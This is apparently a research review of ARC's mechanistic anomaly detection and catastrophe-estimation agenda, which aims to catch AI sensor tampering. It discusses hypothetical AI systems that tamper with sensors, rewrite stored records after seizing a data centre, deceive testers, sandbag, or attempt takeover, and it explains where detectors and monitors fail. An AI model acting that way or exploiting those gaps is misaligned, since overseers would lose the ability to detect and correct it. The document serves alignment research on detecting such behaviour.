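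Trying more detectors does not help much if they all use the same information, so the failure of ten activation detectors provides little more evidence than the failure of one. Johnston and colleagues compared detector scores across tasks and layers. They found a correlation of 0.97 between two detectors based on activations, and 0.99 between one of these and a detector based on sparse autoencoder features. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60.

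### Do failures occur where computation is shared?

Results on addition and sentence pairs suggest that detectors do better when Alice's and Bob's answers require more of the same work, the opposite of what we would expect if shared computation caused the failures. To apply Bob's addition rule, the model presumably works out the correct sum, as it does for Alice, and then raises the first digit. The best detectors separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly on this task. For sentence pairs, Bob's rule only requires spotting a few words, whereas Alice has to understand both sentences. The work seems to overlap much less here, but the activation detectors did little better than guessing. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody has confirmed that the models follow these steps.

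In an earlier report, EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, raised the related possibility that a model computes both Alice's and Bob's answers every time and chooses between them at the end. The researchers replaced internal values from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. In a few tasks, they found that a connection between two late layers strongly affected which behaviour appeared.

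A late choice of this kind does not seem to explain the failures, even though it would mean that most of the computation was shared. The connection mattered for city populations and hemispheres as well as sentence pairs, and the best detectors did well on all three. Sentiment offers perhaps the best hint in these experiments that shared computation makes detection harder. When EleutherAI plotted the model's activations, Alice and Bob cases overlapped at layer 16 and had separated only a little by layer 28. Even so, the offline score shows that detection was still possible.

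Other explanations fit some of the failures at least as well. On three of the tasks in the table, Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Among the science questions, more than 99 percent of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99 percent of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector trained on the easy questions could have mistaken this change for an anomaly. But the population questions had a similar imbalance and the detectors still did very well on Mistral, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

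Johnston and colleagues found that detector performance was more closely linked to the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the total variation. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio helps predict whether a detector will work, but it doesn't explain the failures. Two groups can have nearly the same average activations even if different mechanisms produce their answers.

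High scores are ambiguous too. Mistral barely learned Bob's flawed rule for modular addition, yet the best online detector scored 0.999. The detector must have separated the cases mostly by something other than the flawed rule, perhaps the type of name. A detector like this could score well in an experiment but miss tampering that lacks such a cue.

### Shared knowledge and shared mechanisms

Honest and mistaken answers share some features. Mallen and colleagues found that a simple probe trained on the correct answers could recover them from the final layer almost as well for Bob (0.862) as for Alice (0.867), so the model still represented the correct answer when it gave the wrong one. Probes trained only on Alice's answers also worked on Bob's. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, or 75 percent when trained on easy questions and tested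 on hard ones.

This is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, but it does not mean the two answers have the same mechanism. Bob's answers depend on the flawed rule, either alone or together with the model's representation of the truth. Alice's depend on that representation, so an explanation of them can leave out the rule.

Two papers from 2026 continue the search for knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states, where earlier methods trained a separate decoder. *MechELK* locates features that seem to carry knowledge, then tests whether they have a causal role or only correlate with the right answer. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. In the remaining 21.7 percent, the model may not have known the answer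 or the method may have missed it, so these cases are not evidence of shared mechanisms.

### Why a failed detector proves so little

Tampering and real success share an explanation only if every adequate sub-explanation of the training behaviour also covers the tampering. The detectors in these experiments summarise a model's internal values in one particular way and test whether the result is unusual. A normal result gives very little evidence about the explanations the detector did not test. The mechanisms might even be different but impossible to tell apart efficiently, as in the backdoor theorems.

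What a failed detection method shows also depends on whether any method could have succeeded. Jenner wants harder benchmarks with strong reasons to think they are solvable in principle, so that failure would count strongly against tampering detection. He also notes that any benchmark for which people know the correct answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases. To study shared mechanisms, researchers would also need a case known to be unsolvable because the model produces real and fake successes in the same way.

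### A direct test for a shared mechanism

Researchers could build such a case to check a more direct test. They would start with two small, hand-built predictors for a simulated vault. Each would forecast the sensor readings and whether the diamond will appear at an auction, so both would have the information that the diamond is gone. The first would calculate the sensor readings by tracking the theft. The second would use the security-firm shortcut for the readings and track the theft only to forecast the auction. Both would make the same forecasts, but only the second would have a shared explanation for the readings.

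The test would then go as follows:

1. Divide each predictor into 20 parts. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose which parts to keep.
2. For each choice, replace the output of every omitted part with its output on a randomly chosen trusted case.
3. Keep the choices that preserve at least 99.9 percent of the good-looking sensor forecasts on the trusted set.
4. Check whether any of these choices spoils the good-looking forecast for a theft.

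This test is a rough version of ARC's detection rule, with parts of the predictor standing in for parts of an explanation. If some choice preserves the trusted forecasts but spoils the forecast for the theft, the theft forecast relies on something that the trusted forecasts don't need. If no choice does this, the result supports a shared mechanism. The test should find such a choice for the first predictor and none for the second. If it passed this check, researchers could apply it to small trained predictors, especially on thefts that ordinary detectors miss. Testing each choice on 1,000 cases would take about a billion runs, which is practical only for a very small model.

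Researchers would also need to run the test on honest plans that are unusual in harmless ways. If the test separated these plans from the trusted cases as often as it separated thefts, it would be detecting novelty rather than tampering.

The result would still depend on how researchers divided the predictor. A division into 20 parts could hide a difference that another division would reveal, just as the backdoor in Thomas Read's formula shows only after someone rearranges the calculation. Finding a choice of parts that separates tampering from real success would therefore be stronger evidence than failing to find one. Researchers would have to try many different divisions before failure gave them much reason to believe that the two shared a mechanism.

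## Would an inseparable case be fatal to the approach?

If someone found a case of tampering that no efficient test could distinguish from real success, mechanistic anomaly detection could not work on its own. Paul Christiano accepts this in his post for the Alignment Research Center on telling mechanisms apart. He thinks any approach to alignment would then probably have to use some fact about tampering other than its unusual mechanism.

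How far the damage spreads depends on why the case is inseparable:

| Situation | Mechanistic anomaly detection | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and success share an explanation, but the model has the information that the diamond is gone | Fails | May work, if they can find that information |
| An efficient discriminator exists, but nobody can derive it from the model | Fails | May work, if people or training find the discriminator another way |
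| No efficient discriminator exists | Fails | Cannot detect the tampering by examining the model |

The dishonest security firm's theft is an example of the first situation, because a method that found the predictor's auction forecast would expose the theft. The second situation is like that of mathematicians who knew the Fermat test but had not yet discovered Miller–Rabin. Christiano's wider argument applies when no efficient discriminator exists, or when training cannot find one.

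### What would happen to other methods?

ARC's original proposals for eliciting latent knowledge try to set up training so that honest answers get a low loss, the penalty that training reduces. This helps only if training can find a program that gives honest answers. Suppose experts have labelled a large set of plans, and 1 percent of them involve tampering. A model that always answers "the diamond is safe" is right 99 percent of the time. An honest model would do better, but if no efficient program can pick out the other 1 percent, training cannot produce an honest model, however heavily developers penalise the mistakes.

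Interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal parts do, has the same limit. It could help if a discriminator exists and developers only lack a way to reward a model for using it. But suppose the Fermat test were the best efficient test for primes. A mathematician could understand every step and prove that both primes and Carmichael numbers pass, yet still be unable to tell whether a particular 300-digit number that passed was prime. Similarly, people might understand a predictor completely and still not know whether a particular plan looks good because of tampering.

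Debate and amplification use AI to help people judge things they could not judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts and gives them to AI assistants. To apply either method to the vault, developers would search for hypotheses about the world that people can understand with this help, and keep the ones that predict best. Christiano worries that the hypotheses that predict best would be ones nobody can understand, even with help.

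Developers would then have two unattractive options. They could use the opaque predictor, which returns them to the problem of getting it to report tampering. Or they could use only hypotheses that people understand, and accept that the AI will be less capable. Christiano considers the second outcome more hopeful, because the AI may be uncompetitive but never tamper with anything. But he adds that a large enough disadvantage could be catastrophic unless developers coordinate, presumably because those who took fewer precautions would pull ahead.

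Recursive reward modelling does better in Christiano's analysis. People train AI assistants to help them evaluate another AI's work, use those evaluations to train a more capable AI, and repeat the process. Since the evaluators can inspect the world as well as the model, they don't necessarily need a discriminator, but they need sensors they can protect against an opponent who plans with an opaque predictor. Christiano finds it very plausible that they could protect them, but says this claim probably needs substantial further assumptions about the real world. It would also depend on where people use AI, since some jobs offer far more opportunities to tamper than others.

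Other researchers study how training shapes an AI's values and habits, hoping to produce one that doesn't try to maximise anything. Christiano replies that if planning with a powerful predictor is an effective way to make decisions, these researchers will face the same problem, because either developers will build systems that plan this way or training will produce systems that do it internally. He thinks experiments would help mainly by showing in advance whether the problem is real.

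### Does an AI have to plan with an opaque predictor?

Christiano states two assumptions behind the argument against these other methods. One is that the best way to act competently is to train a sophisticated predictor and use it for planning. The other is that *all* sophisticated predictors fail to separate tampering from success. If only some fail, developers could look for one that separates the two, though it might cost more to train.

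The assumption about planning requires the AI to choose actions because their forecasts look good. The SmartVault has a separate predictor and planner, but a single network that learned to imagine the results of its actions and choose the best-looking ones would also meet this requirement and have the same weakness.

An AI might not need to distinguish tampering from real success in every possible plan if it assembled its plans from steps whose effects people can check, and never accepted a plan merely because its forecast looks good. Large primes can be produced in a similar way. Instead of generating numbers until one passes a test, someone can build a large prime from smaller ones, using a method that proves each new number prime as it goes. They never have to decide whether an arbitrary number is prime.

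Christiano allows for this when he says that a solution might rely on assumptions about "the structure of optimal decision-making". It is hard to know whether such an AI could compete. An unrestricted search covers every plan that the careful method can build and many others, so it would probably find better plans for some tasks. Nobody has shown that the extra plans would matter for the tasks people need done.

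### How soon would the problem matter?

A method can fail in theory and still work in practice. Christiano says that one pathological pair of indistinguishable mechanisms might interest only theorists. It would not show how often real systems fail, or prevent developers from designing methods that get worse gradually instead of collapsing. Even in fairly pessimistic scenarios, he thinks the difficulty may remain "surmountable" for a long time, potentially until AI systems are fairly superhuman.

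He gives no probability for this, but in *Returning to ARC*, published in the summer of 2026, he guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers cannot use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. The estimate covers every cause of breakdown, so the chance of a breakdown caused by indistinguishable mechanisms can be no higher.

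The approach could well fail for other reasons first. Christiano expects monitoring to fail at some point because people who rely on advice they can't trust will not recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. An efficient discriminator might exist at that point, but nobody may have found it. He also thinks no conceptual change is needed to get from a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for a reward to one that tries to take over a government.

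One commenter on the post thinks even this is too optimistic, and doubts that any current technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. As far as the commenter can tell, recent security incidents occurred at similar rates in all companies' models, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replies that developers could push existing methods much further than they do, and that he is more optimistic than the commenter about adjustments to training. If the commenter is right, developers will need better methods well before they reach the limits that concern ARC.

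### Making tampering harder than the task

Christiano also considers how to deal with tampering if the mechanisms really are indistinguishable. He mentions four possible approaches in his introduction but develops only three. The first is to protect the sensors so well that doing the task honestly is easier than faking it.

In Mark Xu's lever example, the planner fakes two sensors for $2 because the wall that saves the diamond costs $3. If developers add two more sensors, each with its own $1 lever, faking all four costs $4, so the planner builds the wall. The planner doesn't have to distinguish the two plans and only has to compare their costs. But if a stronger robber makes a $5 wall necessary, faking becomes cheaper again.

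Developers would therefore have to keep tampering harder than the hardest task they set. Christiano gives some reasons to think they might manage this. AI systems could help design sensors and look for weaknesses in them, so people would not have to outwit the most capable AI on their own. AI systems that plan with opaque predictors would be competing against all the other AI systems. People would only have to settle a debate about whether a recorded set of actions and observations *might* involve tampering, so the sensors would not have to reveal on their own whether a rebellion was under way. People could also reject anything that looked odd in a way that could have been avoided.

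His main objection is that the predictor may have learned to forecast what the dataset will contain, rather than what the sensors will detect. Developers train it on sensor readings recorded in a dataset, which is stored in some data centre. An AI that takes control of the data centre can replace the records with perfect ones, however well people protected the cameras. A predictor of the dataset's contents would therefore forecast excellent readings after a successful rebellion. Developers could try to define a "reading" more narrowly, but the result would depend on how the predictor generalises to situations absent from its training data. ARC turned to mechanistic anomaly detection partly to avoid assumptions about this kind of generalisation.

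Christiano is also uneasy about a world in which all the most capable AI systems would tamper with their sensors if they could, and only the balance of physical power stops them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might upset that balance. He concedes that careful thought about the actual risks might dispel this worry. The objection about stored readings is harder to dismiss, because adding more sensors doesn't address it.

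### Catching an AI that has to try

The second fallback requires weaker sensors, which only have to be good enough that an AI can't tamper with them by accident. Developers would then need to show that an AI that tampers deliberately must be able to tell tampering from honest work, even if its predictor cannot.

Suppose a random sequence of actions saves the diamond once in a trillion tries and fools the sensors once in a trillion trillion. No planner could search that many sequences, so it needs a proposer, a part of the AI that suggests promising actions. If the proposer makes both outcomes a billion times more likely, one suggestion in a thousand saves the diamond and one in a million billion fools the sensors. A planner that tries a few thousand suggestions will almost certainly find a plan that saves the diamond and never encounter tampering. The proposer is dangerous only if it raises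 the odds of tampering far more than it raises the odds of competent action in general.

Christiano hopes that a proposer of this kind would have to contain something that developers could use as a discriminator. The main obstacle he sees is that if a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing two mechanisms, a proposer might also be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them. But the predictor's ability doesn't guarantee the proposer's, and he notes that the example of primes and Carmichael numbers is hard to adapt to proposers.

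One recipe for Carmichael numbers suggests why. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For example, k = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A program that used this recipe would produce Carmichael numbers far more often than chance, but it would also have each number's factors, so anyone who examined the program could see that its output was not prime. This is encouraging, but other effective ways of producing Carmichael numbers might not reveal the factors.

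An AI can also tamper simply by building another agent and telling it to tamper. Since the instruction is short, even a random proposer has some small chance of producing it, and better sensors cannot reduce that chance to zero. Christiano answers that the new agent must still tamper deliberately. If deliberate tampering always involves an efficient way of recognising it, one exists here. He expects the fallback to work for outside agents if and only if it works without them. But developers have to judge the plan before anyone builds the agent, and the way of recognising tampering might exist only inside that agent, which they cannot yet examine.

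### Does a dangerous AI know that it is tampering?

The third fallback is based on how strange an inseparable case would be. If an AI's idea of a human face were connected to its forecasts only as loosely as primality is to the Fermat test, the AI would hardly understand faces. Christiano suggests defining "knowledge" so that any AI worth worrying about knows when it is disempowering people. Researchers would then design methods that detect any tampering the AI knows about, and check that the AI understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply.

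He sketches two ways to do this. One is to show that dangerous AI systems have a mechanical understanding of the world, meaning they understand how its parts work and affect one another. The Fermat test can fail to distinguish primes from other numbers because "is prime" has little internal structure, whereas a robbery has plenty. If mechanical understanding rules out cases like the Fermat test, developers could monitor whether their AI has it. The other way is to define knowledge by the ability to answer certain questions, including honest questions about what is happening, and watch for signs that answering them is becoming harder for the AI.

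Christiano himself calls this fallback a vague catch-all. Checking that an AI usually understands its situation would not be enough, because it might follow most events in detail and use a shortcut for one of them, as in the security firm example. Developers also can't check its answers about tampering that fools them. And if researchers adjusted the definition of knowledge after every missed theft, Ramana Kumar's complaint that nothing could refute the method would apply again.

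Of the three, deliberate tampering has lasted best. ARC has since built the idea into its main plan.

### From explaining behaviour to estimating catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on predicting how often a model would behave catastrophically. Its recent research overview describes a plan in which developers would use the structure they record during training to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. The overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan.

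ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a progress report by Eric Neyman on work done in 2025, starts from a simple version of this plan. Developers build a catastrophe detector, C, which examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. C might consist of several AI models that spend a long time investigating each output. One process then searches for a distribution of inputs, D, on which the model M causes as many catastrophes as possible, while another trains M to cause fewer. Both processes work on the same quantity,

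E[C(M(x))],

which is the probability that M produces a catastrophic output when x comes from D.

Running M on many random inputs is not a workable way to measure this if catastrophes are very rare, and a rare failure can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, much like Xu's AI that waits for day 50.

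Knowing how the system works could greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. Neyman supposes that C returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold. If each holds once in a million cases, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately and multiplying their probabilities takes only about 3 million. Real networks have far more complicated structure, but ARC expects an algorithm to use that structure without any person understanding it.

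ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there is an estimator that, given a short enough explanation of a network's structure, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For instance, if a network outputs "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, estimating that rate from 10,000 random samples typically gives an error of about half a percentage point. The estimator should do at least as well in the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times.

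The estimator also has to be mechanistic, meaning it must not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose there is an argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would suggest an average near 1, but the mechanistic estimator raises its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ until there is a reason to expect the same result on other inputs. If a deceptive model behaved well whenever people tested it, those tests would therefore do little to change the estimate of its behavior elsewhere.

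The best results so far concern untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of successive layers, with random weights. It does this from the weights, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best algorithms were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, over a ten-million-fold range of amounts. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same accuracy. They could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure, with an error below 30 percent.

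These are good results for the first step of the plan, but the method depends on the weights being random. Training can make complicated relationships between units important, and the algorithm would have no way to identify which ones to track. Counting operations also makes the method look somewhat better than it is in practice, because the researchers did not optimise it for real hardware and it often took longer to run than sampling. Christiano says in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it has tried.

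### Does the new plan still need to separate tampering from success?

The approach can handle some kinds of deception without comparing reasons or defining deception. Suppose Hilton's model would openly seize control of a company's computers in 2032. C would flag that output if it were run on it, so a good enough estimator would count it in advance, and training could remove it. Christiano makes the same point about a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose. The estimator would give a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation includes whatever makes the program play worse, but it would never report that the program was not trying.

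But C sees only the model's output and whatever its investigation turns up. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than C could find ways to fool it, and deals with this problem in a footnote. Developers would first make C robust enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. This is the first half of Christiano's second fallback. They would then explain why C usually returns 0 in training, and build an anomaly detector, A, which returns 1 when C returns 0 for an unusual reason. Finally, they would train the model to reduce

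E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

so that it gets a penalty for any output that C calls catastrophic and for any output that C accepts for an unusual reason. The search for dangerous inputs would use the same quantity.

The following invented figures show what this adds and what it would miss:

| Output | Cases in a million | C | A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and C accepts it for the normal reason | 999,983 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
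| Catastrophic, and C recognises it | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophic, but C accepts it for an unusual reason | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic, but C accepts it for the normal reason | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C alone would detect 10 of the 17 catastrophes. Adding A raises the total to 15, and training can act on all of those. The other two are shared-explanation cases, so they carry no penalty. Training could bring the measured total down to zero without preventing either of them. It could also make such cases more common, since a model that replaced a detected catastrophe with an undetectable one would get a better score. The search for dangerous inputs would not help, because it looks for inputs with a high penalty.

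ARC's present plan therefore still depends on separating tampering from real success wherever a catastrophe can fool C. Fewer catastrophes can fool a slower, more thorough C, and C can gather evidence from outside the model. But if C has only the model's forecast and no efficient discriminator exists, no practical amount of extra time will be enough.

Estimating an average may be easier than judging each case. Mathematicians can estimate what share of the numbers that pass the Fermat test are prime without testing any particular number. Similarly, if an explanation has a separate part for tampering, developers might be able to estimate how much tampering contributes to the average, even if they couldn't identify the plans responsible. They could then try to train the model to reduce that contribution. The plan in ARC's footnote doesn't use such estimates, because A judges individual inputs.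 Estimating the average wouldn't help if the explanation were shared, since tampering would have no separate part to measure.

Christiano discusses another way to rely less on separation in his replies under *Returning to ARC*. Developers could ask the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless an investigation would miss the attempt. They could then ask the harder question of what people would find if they shut down every AI and carried out a large investigation at the most damning moment. The estimator would only predict the result, so nobody would have to actually investigate.

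This is a hypothetical version of the first fallback, with a very thorough investigation in place of extra cameras. It partly answers the objection about the data centre, because people can choose a moment before the AI has altered the records. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". He says ARC will eventually have to return to the philosophical work of referring to the causes of observations. For example, it might define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some ideas about why this should work but admits they are far from complete.

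The Alignment Research Center overview raises the same difficulty in another form. Its author wants an AI that improves the world as the user will eventually judge it, without influencing the user to judge it favourably. He calls telling these apart a real technical problem and suggests that mechanistic anomaly detection could help solve it. He also thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align an AI to. Calling anomaly detection optional has therefore postponed the problem of hacked cameras, and ARC has not yet chosen another way to solve it.

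### What would the research be worth without separation?

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, gives the ambitious plan roughly no chance of working, and acknowledges that this may sound overconfident. His doubts extend well beyond sensor tampering, to whether ARC can find adequate explanations at all. He still thinks the research has a decent chance of producing a useful technique, much as interpretability produced sparse autoencoders. If that is all ARC achieves, he would judge the work by the same standards as other interpretability research, and not hold the failure of the larger plan against it.

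Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, sees more value between those two outcomes. He thinks the best case for ARC's work is a formal theory of heuristic arguments that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. He regards anomaly detection and rare-event estimation as trial applications that ARC may revise. He expects that thorough explanations of networks would be useful for something, and probably for quite a lot, even if nobody could use them to distinguish tampering from success.

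Matolcsi replied that Hilton's more limited goal still faces a problem he considers central. Some facts about a language model have no further explanation inside it. For example, it continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data. An explanation has to accept such facts as given, but if it also accepts "the model behaves well when people ask it to", it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi did not see how ARC would decide which facts an explanation may accept, or what important application would not require that decision.

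After more thought, Hilton largely agreed. Any realistic model that poses an alignment problem will have learned from real data, so ARC cannot avoid the question for long. The only application he could find that might avoid it was estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe occurs on formally defined inputs, and he did not find that especially compelling. He still preferred to develop the theory of explanations first, because he expected it to make the question about data more concrete.

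ARC now takes the bolder position that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about the outside data can be assumed without explanation, and ARC prefers the simplest set of such facts from which it can derive the model's behaviour. The assumption "this model always behaves well" would be roughly as complicated as the model itself. ARC cannot yet explain trained networks in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter. Once it can, it expects to be able to test this approach to real data fairly quickly.
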